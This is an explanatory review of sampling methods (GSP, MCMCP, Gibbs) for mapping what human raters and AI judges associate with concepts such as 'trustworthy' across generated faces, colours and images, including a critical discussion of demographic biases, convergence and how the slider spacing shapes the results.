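*Mapping the representational geometry of subjective face identity discrimination* uses Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates faces from an identity embedding. The researchers started from 240 faces and changed each one gradually along several lines in the latent space. Forty people judged whether pairs of faces along these lines showed the same person. These judgements measure how far one can move in each direction before a face seems to become someone else, but not which faces people associate with a concept.

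Diffusion models also lack an obvious place to attach the sliders, and each possible place would give a different map. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several candidates, including the initial noise, the representation of the text prompt, the compressed image and the activity in each layer of the network.

Newer research on speech has mostly focused on finding one good voice for a user. *VoiceX* (2024), for example, lets people guide an evolutionary search through the speaker embeddings of a speech model. The computer proposes voices, the user selects some, and the next proposals build on those. This can produce a suitable voice without estimating how many other voices would also suit the user.

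People could also use the trained sliders that Cherep and colleagues used, which would solve the problem of where to attach the controls. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the pace of Peterson and colleagues' participants, people would take about 26 hours in total to complete Cherep and colleagues' ten chains for one criterion. Paying them the $9 an hour that Harrison and colleagues paid would cost about $235, not including platform fees or the images.

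## Using a model as the judge instead of a person

The chain works the same way if an AI model makes the choices instead of a person, but the map then describes what that model associates with the criterion. Cherep and colleagues think this is worth knowing because people increasingly rely on such models to make decisions about others, such as screening job applicants.

An experiment on pictures then involves two models, a generator that draws the pictures and a judge that chooses between them. The map describes the judge, but as with human participants, the generator limits the map to certain pictures and can add correlations of its own.

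An AI judge doesn't get tired, and the researcher can start every comparison in a fresh conversation so earlier trials don't influence it. The researcher can also partly control the choice sharpness γ, because language models have a temperature setting that makes their answers more or less random. If a model answers immediately with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles γ. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, so the chain would stop at the nearest peak.

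### GPT-4 and colour codes

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) replaced the human judge with GPT-4. They asked it about the colours of chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. GPT-4 read and wrote each colour as three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness, and never saw the colour itself, so no image generator could influence the results.

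They tried four methods, with 500 steps each. Three of the methods involve sampling, and they repeated those four times. They compared the results with the human colour maps that Harrison and colleagues made with GSP. The table shows the Hellinger distance averaged over the six words. This distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no overlap.

| Method | GPT-4's task | Average distance from the human maps |
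|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Write a complete colour code for the word | 0.96 |
| Direct sampling | Say whether a random code matches the word | 0.96 |
| MCMC | Choose between the current code and a proposed one | 0.91 |
| Gibbs sampling | Fill in one missing number in a code | 0.95 |

MCMC came closest to the human maps, but its average distance from them was still near the maximum. Two maps, each spread evenly over the same number of colours, would be about this far apart if they shared fewer than a fifth of their colours. The smallest distance for any word and method was 0.80.

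Some of this distance comes from chance rather than from GPT-4's associations. The researchers divided the colour space into 1,800 bins, but the human experiment produced only about 150 points per word. If a concept filled 100 bins evenly, two samples of these sizes from it would be about 0.4 apart by chance. The human chains also passed on the average of several people's answers, which narrows a map, so the maps may differ in width as well as in colour.

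Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two adaptive methods, MCMC and Gibbs sampling, did significantly better than the other two. Their figures support this for MCMC, but Gibbs sampling did hardly better than asking about random codes. Its chains converged fastest, typically within ten steps, but on average its peaks were farther from the human ones than the peaks from random codes were.

### Choosing between images instead of moving a slider

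In August 2026, Cherep and colleagues applied the approach to pictures, using the image generator FLUX. They covered four domains (faces, paintings, objects and photographs of city scenes), each with its own ten sliders. The 23 criteria included "trustworthy" for faces, "cheap" for paintings, "throwable" for objects and "manipulated" for photographs. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. Each judge completed ten chains of 2,000 trials for every criterion, for a total of 1.84 million choices across all judges.

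GPT-4 could fill in a missing number in a colour code because the number itself specified the colour, but a model can't know what a position on a FLUX slider looks like until FLUX has drawn the picture. The researchers therefore used their hybrid of GSP and MCMCP, which changes one slider per trial and asks for a two-way choice:

1. The computer sets all ten sliders to starting values, and FLUX draws the face.
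2. The computer takes one slider, for example "smiling" at 0.30, and draws a new value for it at random between 0 and 1, such as 0.85. The other nine sliders stay where they are.
3. FLUX draws the face with the new value.
4. The judge sees both faces in random order and says which one better matches "trustworthy".
5. The chosen face becomes the current one, and the computer moves on to the next slider.

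The new value is drawn uniformly from the slider's whole range, so the proposals are symmetric and the judge's choice acts as Barker acceptance. A slider can also move from one end to the other in a single trial. The current picture carries over from one trial to the next, so a sweep of ten trials needs only about 11 pictures.

The researchers also tried small steps around the current value, using software that adjusted the step width to aim for a 27% acceptance rate. The width often shrank below 0.1, but the judges still accepted only 5 to 15% of the proposals, and the chains barely moved. For "youthful" faces with Gemini as the judge, the median R-hat was 7.28. All ten sliders shared one step width, so a separate width for each might have worked better.

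To check the algorithm itself, the researchers ran it on plain colour tiles with Qwen as the judge, using the eight words that Harrison and colleagues had used with people. For every word, the centre of the map was a suitable colour, such as yellow for lemon and light purple for lavender. The method can therefore find the right region in a three-dimensional space with no generator, but ten-dimensional spaces of FLUX images proved harder.

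### What the models associated with each criterion

The table gives the median slider setting in some of the face maps. A median of 0.5 indicates no overall preference in either direction.

| Criterion | Slider label | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | Eyeglasses | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hardworking | Eyeglasses | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Fun | Smiling | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
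| Trustworthy | Smiling | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Trustworthy | Feminine | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy | Eyeglasses | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All four models agreed on the two clearest results, glasses for "intelligent" and smiles for "fun". Cherep and colleagues also report smiling as the top slider for "trustworthy", but its average was 0.65, compared with 0.63 for the "feminine" slider. For Claude and GPT, the "feminine" slider was higher. The models also disagreed about whether glasses make a face look more or less trustworthy.

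Preferences were generally weaker outside the face domain. The average map for "beautiful" paintings showed a preference for ornate detail, and "manipulated" photographs tended to be black and white or to have very dark shadows. For "authentic", the highest slider was only 0.05 above that criterion's typical slider, whereas for "intelligent" the glasses slider was 0.33 above.

A flat map can also mean that the sliders don't control anything relevant. When GPT judged which objects were "sittable", all ten medians were between 0.45 and 0.54. But FLUX was instructed to draw a decorative object with a unique shape, and the sliders had labels such as "antique", "metallic" and "iridescent". None of the labels referred to size or a flat seat. GPT may be able to judge what people can sit on, even though these sliders gave it no way to show that.

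### Demographic associations

Several sliders had labels related to ethnicity or sex. All four models set the "East Asian" and "masculine/receding hairline" sliders below the middle for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". They also set the "feminine" slider below the middle for "criminal" and, more weakly, for "intelligent".

| Criterion | Slider label | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Qwen |
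|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | East Asian | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Hardworking | East Asian | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Youthful | East Asian | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Youthful | Child | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Criminal | Masculine/receding hairline | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Criminal | Feminine | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Cherep and colleagues describe these results as candidate biases that deserve further scrutiny. They stress that the medians depend on FLUX and the sliders as well as the judge. Their experiment can't show whether a preference comes from the judge's original training, later adjustments to the judge, or the generator. It also doesn't show that the same preference would affect real decisions, such as which applicant a model recommends.

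The agreement between models is unlikely to be due to chance. For about 40% of the 80 combinations of face criterion and slider, all four medians were on the same side of 0.5. Four unrelated judges would agree this way 12.5% of the time. But all four models judged pictures from the same generator, so they may have been responding to the same side effects of a slider.

Some sliders may change features that their labels don't cover. The top candidate descriptions for the "East Asian" slider included bloodshot eyes and freckled skin, so a judge that lowers this slider for "attractive" may be avoiding East Asian features, bloodshot eyes or both. The candidates for the "masculine" slider included crow's feet, so age may explain part of its results. For "youthful", all four models set the "East Asian" slider higher than the "child" slider, which is hard to explain if both labels are accurate.

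To separate these explanations, researchers could make pairs of faces that differ in apparent ethnicity but match in age, skin condition and expression, and ask the models to choose between them. The maps can help researchers decide which of these tests to run first.

### Agreement and convergence

The researchers measured agreement between models by ranking the sliders by their medians and correlating the rankings for each pair of models. Correlations were highest for photographs (0.42 to 0.69), lower for faces and objects (0.30 to 0.56), and lowest for paintings (0.07 to 0.30). Cherep and colleagues suggest that models agree when a concept has a clear visual sign, such as traces of editing in a photograph, and respond to different features when the concept is vague.

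The correlations for paintings may be low simply because of random error and poor convergence. Claude's medians all lay between 0.35 and 0.61, so small random errors could easily change their order. Gemini and Qwen had stronger preferences, but the median R-hat values show that their chains had not converged.

| Judge | Paintings | Photographs | Objects | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
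| GPT-5.4 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 1.60 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.33 |

None of these medians meets the 1.01 standard, although several come close. Gemini accepted only about 7% of proposals for paintings, so a typical slider moved only about 14 times in a whole chain. Longer chains would help, as would proposals better suited to such a selective judge.

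The demographic results come from the face domain, where no model's chains converged well. With an R-hat of 1.33, the median from ten chains has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Gemini's 0.16 for "East Asian" and "attractive" is too far from 0.5 for this error to explain, but a setting of 0.47 or 0.53 isn't evidence of a preference. The published ranges around the medians can't be used to estimate this error because they measure the spread of the samples.

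Gemini had the most extreme medians in both directions, but it may not have the strongest associations. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses AI judges to rank language models, gives each judge its own sharpness value, γ, because some choose more decisively than others. It also proves that these values can be estimated only relative to one another. Suppose utility rises steadily from 0 at one end of a slider to 2 at the other. A judge with a γ of 1 would have a median of 0.72, and one with the same utility and a γ of 3 would have a median of 0.88. Rankings within each model are therefore safer to compare than the medians themselves.

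### Comparison with simpler questions

Cherep and colleagues also tested whether they needed a chain. They started with random settings for ten sliders, then varied one and kept the other nine fixed. In one version, the judge rated each picture from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the criterion. In the other, the judge saw two pictures from the same series and picked the better match. The researchers converted the answers into a separate map for each slider.

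These maps were flatter than those from the chains and often ranked the sliders differently. This disagreement tended to be greater when the correlations between sliders were stronger (Spearman's ρ = 0.63, p = 0.02), as one would expect if the judges responded to combinations of features.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. A correlation of 0.63 with a p-value of 0.02 implies only about 13 or 14 data points. Poor convergence could produce the same pattern. If ten chains get stuck in ten different places, the pooled samples will show correlations between sliders that have nothing to do with the judge's preferences. The medians will also be less accurate, so they will disagree more with any other method. Repeating the analysis with only the well-converged chains would help rule this out.

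The disagreement may have other causes. The version with pairs of pictures assumed that utility rises or falls in a straight line along the slider, so it could not represent a preference for a middle setting. The chains' sharper maps aren't necessarily better, because a chain that rarely moves piles up its samples on a few values, which makes a map look more informative than it is.

Both simpler methods showed the judge pictures, and neither included a direct question in words, such as whether East Asian people are less trustworthy. The comparison therefore doesn't test the researchers' claim that direct prompting fails to reveal these associations.

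### Whether a model's choices fit a single utility

The formula for the map assumes that all the judge's choices depend on a single utility ℓ(z). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides evidence against this for language models. In the study, seven open models repeatedly compared every pair of 50 items. The four tasks included choosing the funnier joke and deciding which person a runaway car should hit.

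If a judge with a single noisy utility usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B or B to C. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

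Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings, much as a group of people with different opinions would. Using several rankings often predicted new choices better than using one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks and still broke the rule.

Such cycles could flatten a map. Take four faces: a plain one, one with glasses, one with glasses and a smile, and one with only a smile. Suppose a judge picks each face over the one before it 70% of the time, and the plain face over the last one just as often. The chain will keep going round the four faces and spend 25% of its time on each. The map will be flat and R-hat close to 1, although the judge had a clear preference in every comparison.

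Cherep and colleagues expect the choice rule to hold better for pictures that differ in only one slider, but every comparison in this cycle changes only one feature. To look for cycles, researchers would have to ask a model about the same small set of faces many times.

AI judges can also favour whichever option comes first or second. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that this bias makes it problematic to apply the usual choice formula directly to a model's answers. Showing the pictures in random order, as Cherep and colleagues did, stops the bias from pushing the chain in one direction, but the bias still makes the judge's preferences look weaker. Suppose a judge would pick the better of two faces 73% of the time without the bias. If the bias raises that to 95% when the better face comes first and lowers it to 27% when that face comes second, the average is only 61%, and the map will be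 too wide.

Near-deterministic answers cause a different problem. For example, a model might be given the result that 7 of 10 coin flips were heads and predict the number of heads in 100 more. A computer then simulates ten new flips at the predicted rate, and the cycle repeats. If the model's answers were drawn at random from the probabilities it assigns, the predictions would eventually reveal its prior assumptions about coins. But if it always repeats the proportion it was just given, the flips will drift until they are all heads or all tails, and then stay that way. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model's prior assumptions allow only coins that always land the same way.

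Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, call such a result a "false prior" and recommend starting the chain from different values to detect it. GPT-4o mini failed this test even at a temperature of 1, because its final distribution depended on the starting value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B passed. All the models passed when the question was about life expectancy instead of coins, so a model may be suitable for one sampling task but not another.

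### Whether filled-in answers form one distribution

A language model can also act as a Gibbs sampler by filling in missing values, as GPT-4 did with the colour codes. Its answers need to be consistent with a single joint distribution, which gives a probability to every complete combination of values. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* that the answers can be inconsistent even with only two variables.

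Suppose a model completing a description of a trustworthy face gives glasses a probability of 50% whether or not the face is smiling, but gives a smile a probability of 80% if the face has glasses and 20% if it doesn't. No joint distribution fits both sets of probabilities, because if glasses don't depend on smiling, smiling can't depend on glasses. A chain that updates one randomly chosen feature at each step averages the two sets, as it did with the judge who was sharper about one tile than the other. The face will have both features or neither 65% of the time, halfway between the 50% and 80% that the two sets imply.

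*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) studies this kind of chain in general. One of its examples is a cat described by its breed, age, coat and hours of sleep. At each step, the prompt lists all but one of the features, in random order, and the model fills in the missing one. As long as every answer has some chance of occurring, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, even if the model's answers contradict one another.

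The model could also write the whole description in one pass, taking the features in random order. The chain is guaranteed to give the same distribution as this method only if the order of the known features doesn't affect the next answer and the probability of a complete description doesn't depend on which feature comes last. Choi and colleagues say these conditions don't hold in general, so they regard the stationary distribution as a compromise among the model's answers.

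The compromise can improve accuracy. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether proposed solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. It was right 53% of the time when it judged each solution separately, and 79% of the time when it judged 64 solutions in a single pass with its earlier answers in view. Repeatedly revising one answer at a time, with the other 63 in view, raised accuracy to 89%. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, revision raised the single-pass accuracy only from 72% to 74%.

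These gains show that a model's separate answers contain information that a single pass misses. But there is no known correct answer for what the model associates with a word such as "trustworthy", so the gains can't show that the stationary distribution is the best description of it. The researchers also chose the burn-in length by rule of thumb and did not calculate R-hat.

Choi and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require the model to choose at random with the right probabilities. They offered it a bet, priced at random between $0 and $100, that paid $100 if the proposed value was more plausible than the current one. A model that is 75% sure should accept any price below $75, so the random prices would produce the correct acceptance rate even from a deterministic judge. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to accept or refuse bets at random. A larger model that reasoned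 step by step did somewhat better.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a model's answers are consistent. A computer can easily check whether two small tables of probabilities are consistent with each other. Emerson (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* that this check becomes intractable when compact circuits calculate the probabilities. Neural networks are also compact compared with the tables they would replace, so an exact check of a large model is probably infeasible.

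A researcher could instead look for the single distribution closest to all the answers, but Wu and colleagues show that the closest distribution depends on how much weight each question gets. In their tests on a model for tabular data, improving the fit to predictions in one direction did not always improve it in the other.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoid chains by reading the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer and fitting one set of underlying preferences to many questions. In a test of the method, small models had to say how far a code had shifted the letters in a message. Each model preferred certain shifts, even though the messages were random letters with no right answer. This approach removes the noise of random choices, but it needs access to the model's probabilities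 and a fixed list of answers. Cheng and colleagues caution that the fitted preferences summarise the model's behaviour and are not something stored inside it.

### Comparing models with people

People could use the same FLUX sliders as the models, and Cherep and colleagues note that the resulting maps would be directly comparable. They report no human chains with these sliders, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.4 associates glasses with intelligence more or less strongly than people do. Faces that people made for "intelligent" with StyleGAN also often had glasses, but that experiment used a different generator and different sliders. Human data do exist for the colour tiles, but the researchers don't report a numerical distance between the human and model maps.

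In *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) ran people and GPT-4 through the same procedure, using sentences instead of images. One participant read a sentence and named its tone, such as "grateful". Another wrote a new sentence in that tone, a third named the tone of the new sentence, and so on. In total, 955 people took part in these chains, and GPT-4 completed a separate set with the same instructions.

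The most common tone in the human chains was "grateful", with 4% of the answers, while in GPT-4's chains it was "excited", with 25%. The human answers had an entropy of 5.48 bits, equivalent to about 45 equally common tones. GPT-4's answers had 3.10 bits, equivalent to about nine. The tones' frequencies in the human and GPT-4 chains were only moderately correlated (0.39).

GPT-4 clearly used a narrower range of tones in this task than the group of people did. But the human chains combined the vocabularies and habits of hundreds of people, while all of GPT-4's answers came from one model. A single person completing an entire chain might also keep returning to a few favourite words, so Huang and colleagues' result doesn't show that GPT-4's representation of tone is narrower than an individual's.

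## What a map measures: the person, the generator or the procedure

Two maps may differ because the judges hold different concepts, or because of the generator, the spacing of the sliders, the way people shared the chains, or noise in their answers. Researchers can test for most of these causes, but they usually need an extra experiment.

### Gaps and correlations in the generator

A map can't contain anything that the generator can't produce. Harrison and colleagues note that this isn't a problem for colour, because some combination of hue, saturation and lightness comes close to every visible colour. But their speech experiment altered recordings of one woman, so its maps can't show how people imagine a sad man sounds. Cherep and colleagues, who used FLUX, had to run a chain to look for elderly faces before they learned that their sliders might not reach them.

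Correlations between features are harder to notice, because the map looks complete. Suppose half the faces in a slider space are old, and 60% of the old faces but 20% of the young ones have glasses. One judge thinks old faces look intelligent and ignores glasses, while another thinks faces with glasses look intelligent and ignores age. Both have a γ of 1 and give a utility of 2 to the faces they favour and 0 to the rest.

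| Faces | Old | With glasses | With glasses, among old faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slider settings | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Map of the judge who cares about age | 88% | 55% | 60% |
| Map of the judge who cares about glasses | 68% | 83% | 92% |

Both maps have more old faces and more glasses than random settings would produce, so either judge could seem to link intelligence with both age and glasses. But the last column shows that, among old faces, glasses are no more common than usual in the first judge's map and far more common in the second's. This check needs many faces, and it is impossible if the generator puts glasses on every old face.

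A second generator can help if it lacks the correlation. If 40% of its faces had glasses at every age, the first judge's map would have glasses on 40% of faces and the second judge's on 83%. But two generators trained on photographs from the internet may well share the same correlations. Glasses appeared in maps of "intelligent" made with both StyleGAN and FLUX, but this is weak evidence that the link comes from the judges, because older people may wear glasses more often in both sets of training pictures. The version of StyleGAN trained on paintings might have provided a better test, since painted portraits probably follow different conventions, but Harrison and colleagues did not count the glasses in those faces.

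The strongest check uses stimuli that no generator made. For instance, researchers could photograph the same people with and without glasses and ask new participants how intelligent they look. Peterson and colleagues partly did this by testing real Flickr photographs, but they still used BiGAN's latent space to compare the photographs with the map.

### How the sliders are spaced

Suppose z measures the strength of a smile from 0 to 1, and a judge with no preference stops the slider at random. If the slider's positions are evenly spaced in z, the median smile is 0.5. If they are evenly spaced in z², the same judge's median smile is 0.71, because the middle of the slider is where z² = 0.5.

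More generally, if the slider position s is an increasing function h(z), the chain's density over z is

π(z) ∝ h′(z) exp(γℓ(z)),

where h′(z) measures how much of the slider's length is given to smiles near z. The first factor comes entirely from the researcher.

The slider's scale limits the claim that a map can equal the concept's distribution, p(z|C). A judge compares two faces without seeing their coordinates, so the odds of choosing one over the other can't depend on the slider's spacing, but the ratio of their probability densities does. If choices match the densities on one scale, they won't match them on a scale that stretches some parts of the range more than others. The map's highest point, measured on the slider's own scale, is still the judge's favourite stimulus, but the median and width can change with the slider's spacing.

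The effect can be large in real stimulus spaces. Very pale colours, with a lightness above 90 out of 100, make up 10% of the space that Harrison and colleagues used for their colour words, but only 0.4% of the space of red, green and blue values. A judge who answered at random would therefore produce very pale colours 25 times as often with the first set of sliders as with the second. Hue makes almost no visible difference to a very pale or very dark colour, so a flat distribution of hue for "cloud" wouldn't mean that people accept green clouds. For this reason, Harrison and colleagues plotted the distribution of hue for only four of their eight words.

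The StyleGAN sliders had a similar effect. Each ran from two standard deviations below the mean to two above. If the positions were evenly spaced, half of them were more than one standard deviation from the mean, compared with about 32% of ordinary StyleGAN faces. Even random answers would have produced more unusual faces than the generator normally does.

Cherep and colleagues treat a median of 0.5 as the "no-preference point". This is correct for a judge who chooses at random, because the computer draws each proposal evenly from the whole slider. But distance from 0.5 is a poor measure of preference strength. For example, suppose two sliders each add a smile at some point along their length, and a judge with γ equal to 1 gives smiling faces a utility of 1 and all others 0.

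| Where the smile appears | Median slider setting | Smiling faces at random settings | Smiling faces in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0.67 | 20% | 40% |
| Above 0.2 | 0.56 | 80% | 92% |

The slider with the higher median has far fewer smiling faces in its map, and its median face doesn't smile. Yet the judge's preference is the same in both rows. For "trustworthy" faces, the "smiling" slider led the "feminine" one by only 0.02, so a small change in either slider's spacing could reverse their order.

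Comparing the images themselves is safer. In both rows of the table, the odds of a smile are 2.7 times what they would be at random settings, which is exactly the ratio the judge's utility implies. Researchers can calculate it just by counting the smiles in the map and in a set of images made with random settings. They could also ask people how strong the smile looks at several positions, then respace the slider so that equal movements change the smile by amounts that look equal. This would make medians easier to compare, but each starting face might need its own spacing.

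### Chains shared by people who disagree

In the earlier example, half the participants trust young, smiling faces and the other half trust old, serious ones. A shared chain produces all four combinations of age and expression equally often, so half the faces are young and serious or old and smiling, which neither group trusts. The map is the same as one from a judge with no preferences.

The problem is that the software assigns people to faces at random. Let p_i be the distribution for person i, z₁ the expression and z₂ the age. To sample from an equal mixture of everyone's distributions, the chain would have to draw the next expression from

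p(z₁ | z₂) = Σ_i w_i p_i(z₁ | z₂), where w_i = p_i(z₂) / Σ_j p_j(z₂).

The weight w_i is large for people whose concept includes faces of the current age, so an old face should nearly always go to someone whose concept includes old faces. Random assignment gives everyone the same weight instead. Takabatake and Akaho explain that a chain with random assignment still has a single stationary distribution if the computer also picks the sliders at random and every combination is reachable, but that distribution need not be the mixture.

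A map made from several people's judgements need not reflect their average. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues show this for a related method, iterated learning, in *When extremists win*. In one simulation, each learner saw ten sentences in an artificial language, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and then produced ten sentences for the next learner. Half the learners weakly expected the rule to apply about 67% of the time, and the other half strongly expected it to apply about 9% of the time. The average expectation was 38%, but the chains of learners settled on using the rule 27% of the time.

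The learners with weak expectations adapted to what they saw and followed the rule only 36% of the time. Those with strong expectations changed little, from 9% to 17.5%. In a more extreme simulation, 95% of the learners had no bias and 5% were almost certain that the rule always applied. The rule then appeared in nearly 80% of sentences. Navarro and colleagues conclude that large individual differences make iterated learning untenable for measuring people's biases.

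GSP can produce the same kind of distortion. Suppose half the participants always choose navy for a suit, while the other half only want the jacket and trousers to match and like grey as much as navy. Once one person makes the jacket navy, everyone who then chooses the trousers' colour will make them navy too, either from preference or to match. The chain stays navy from then on, whereas a quarter of the suits would be grey in an equal mixture of the two groups' concepts.

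Some researchers state openly that they assume all participants share the same prior. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024), which uses a form of MCMCP to study what people expect networks to look like, lists this among the conditions for its chains to recover that prior.

Harrison and colleagues instead count differences between people as part of the noise in utility. They recognise that one person's answers may be related, but argue that this "never manifests" in an across-participant chain because each person contributes only one answer. That addresses relations between trials, but their derivation also needs the noise to be independent from one slider position to the next. Someone who likes old faces will tend to favour every position at the old end of the slider, so differences between people can break this assumption even within a single trial.

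The speech experiment is somewhat reassuring, because individual and shared chains gave similar average settings and similar ratings. The average settings could match even if listeners disagreed, just as half the faces in the trustworthiness example are young under either arrangement. The ratings are better evidence, because voices that suited nobody should have been rated lower. Listeners probably didn't disagree sharply about how sad, happy and angry voices sound.

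### How people's judgements differ

Whether it is reasonable to pool people's judgements depends on how people disagree as well as how much. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) compared several kinds of disagreement using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In the simplest model with individual differences, everyone prefers the same end of each dimension, but people weight the dimensions differently. A more flexible model also lets people prefer opposite ends. Higashi tested how well each model could use 10 to 20 judgements from a new person to predict that person's other judgements.

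Differences in weights were generally enough to explain how people's preferences for faces varied. Among 2,501 people who rated the attractiveness of 102 faces, only 1.6% had overall preferences that pointed away from the group's. Among 60 people who each rated 5,500 faces, nobody did. If people differ only in their weights, a shared chain should still move towards the correct end of each slider, although its width will combine sharper and weaker preferences from many people.

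For artworks, however, raters differed most in how much they liked abstract or figurative art, and 28% were on the opposite side of this dimension from the group as a whole. Preferences varied continuously from one side to the other, so these raters did not form a separate group. If 28% firmly wanted the opposite setting on two sliders, 40% of the images from a shared chain would combine one setting from each side. The real effect would probably be smaller, since people near the middle have only weak preferences.

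The amount of disagreement also depended on who took part. In the main set of art ratings, 9.6% of raters had overall preferences that pointed away from the group's. Among 129 university students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks, the figure was 3.1%. A shared chain that works for one group may therefore fail for another, even with the same pictures. The contrast between faces and artworks needs further testing, because Higashi reanalysed existing data without registering the hypotheses in advance, and no dataset included ratings of both from the same people.

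Pooling is not always safe for faces. When Harrison and colleagues asked people whom they would like to date, men and women made mostly opposite choices, and a chain shared by both groups would have mixed those choices. But demographic groups may often be a poor guide to how people judge. Higashi's estimates of people's preferences revealed little about their age, sex or ethnic background. Researchers could instead collect 20 ratings from each participant first, then group people who judge alike.

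This could help explain why the StyleGAN chains for "trustworthy" never produced highly rated faces. Earlier studies that Higashi cites found that differences between raters explain about as much of the variation in judgements of trustworthiness as differences between faces do. To test whether disagreement was the cause, each participant could complete a whole chain alone and then rate the result along with other people's results. If people find only the faces from their own chains trustworthy, the shared chains probably failed because of disagreement. If they don't trust even those faces, the sliders may not control something they look for, or the chains may be too short.

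A map of what people associate with a word is not evidence about the people in the pictures. Harrison and colleagues stress that a link between glasses and perceived intelligence doesn't mean people who wear glasses are more intelligent. They compare this mistake to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They also advise against using GSP results to train other systems unless researchers make it absolutely clear that the purpose is to study stereotypes.

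### Noise and unfinished chains

Disagreement between people and indecision within each person can look the same in a shared chain. Suppose people as a group choose each of two faces half the time. If everyone is undecided, a person who sees the pair again will repeat their choice 50% of the time. If half the people choose the first face 90% of the time and the other half choose the second 90% of the time, each person will repeat their choice 82% of the time, but two randomly chosen people will still agree 50% of the time.

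Repeated trials can therefore separate the two. Harrison and colleagues included four to eight repeated trials at the end of most experiments, but used them only to calculate a bonus of up to a dollar for consistency. Even so, such trials measure γ multiplied by the difference in utility, not γ alone, so a careless judge with strong preferences gives the same answers as a careful judge with weak ones.

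Chains that are too short also add error. Besides R-hat, Cherep and colleagues use a check based on prediction. They estimate the distribution of each slider from all the chains except one, then predict which proposals the judge accepted in the remaining chain. They predict acceptance whenever the proposed value is at least as common in the other chains as the current value. Random guessing would be right half the time. Low accuracy may mean that the chains have settled in different places, or that the judge responds to combinations of sliders, which this check doesn't account for. Like R-hat, the check can't detect a region that every chain missed.

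### What ratings can't validate

High ratings from new people show that the samples fit the concept, but not that they cover it. A map that covers less of the concept can even get higher ratings. Suppose red and green apples both count as apples, but red ones score 3.8 out of 4 and green ones 3.4. A chain stuck on red apples will have a higher average rating than one that visits both. Aggregation makes this outcome more likely.

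To measure coverage, researchers need examples that the chain didn't choose. Harrison and colleagues had people rate 4,000 random colours, which was a good test of this kind, but they only compared the curves by eye and didn't calculate how much of each concept the maps covered. They also caution that the relation between a rating and a utility may not be simple.

The same idea can work for faces if the concept isn't too rare. Suppose people rate 1,000 random faces and find 50 of them very trustworthy. If only 20 of those lie in the mapped region, the map covers about 40% of the concept, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. But 1,000 random stick figures would probably include no giraffes. Researchers could then ask people to adjust all the sliders freely until they get a good giraffe, and check whether the map includes the results. Neither test can detect giraffes that the generator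 can't produce.

### Whether the model uses the concept

An accurate map shows which latent points produce stimuli that people place under a concept, which is useful for finding or controlling those stimuli. It doesn't show that the generator computes anything corresponding to the concept.

In the colour experiment, GSP found a region for "lavender", although the generator is just a short formula that converts hue, saturation and lightness into a colour on a screen. The formula contains nothing about lavender, and StyleGAN could likewise contain nothing about "trustworthy". If the network were replaced with a table that stored the picture for every latent point, people would make the same choices and produce the same map. The map depends only on which picture belongs to which point, so it can't be used to distinguish between two systems that produce those pictures in different ways.

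In the FLUX experiments, the prompt for every face asked for an ID photo of a person against a white background. Only the judge read the criterion, "trustworthy". FLUX may well have learned something about that word from captions, but these maps don't test whether it did.

The sliders provide limited causal evidence. If moving one slider adds glasses while everything else stays fixed, that setting causes the glasses to appear. To find out how, researchers would have to look inside the network. They could look for a feature that is strongly active for faces inside the "trustworthy" region and weakly active for faces outside it. This correlation would not show that the feature represents trustworthiness, because it might represent smiling.

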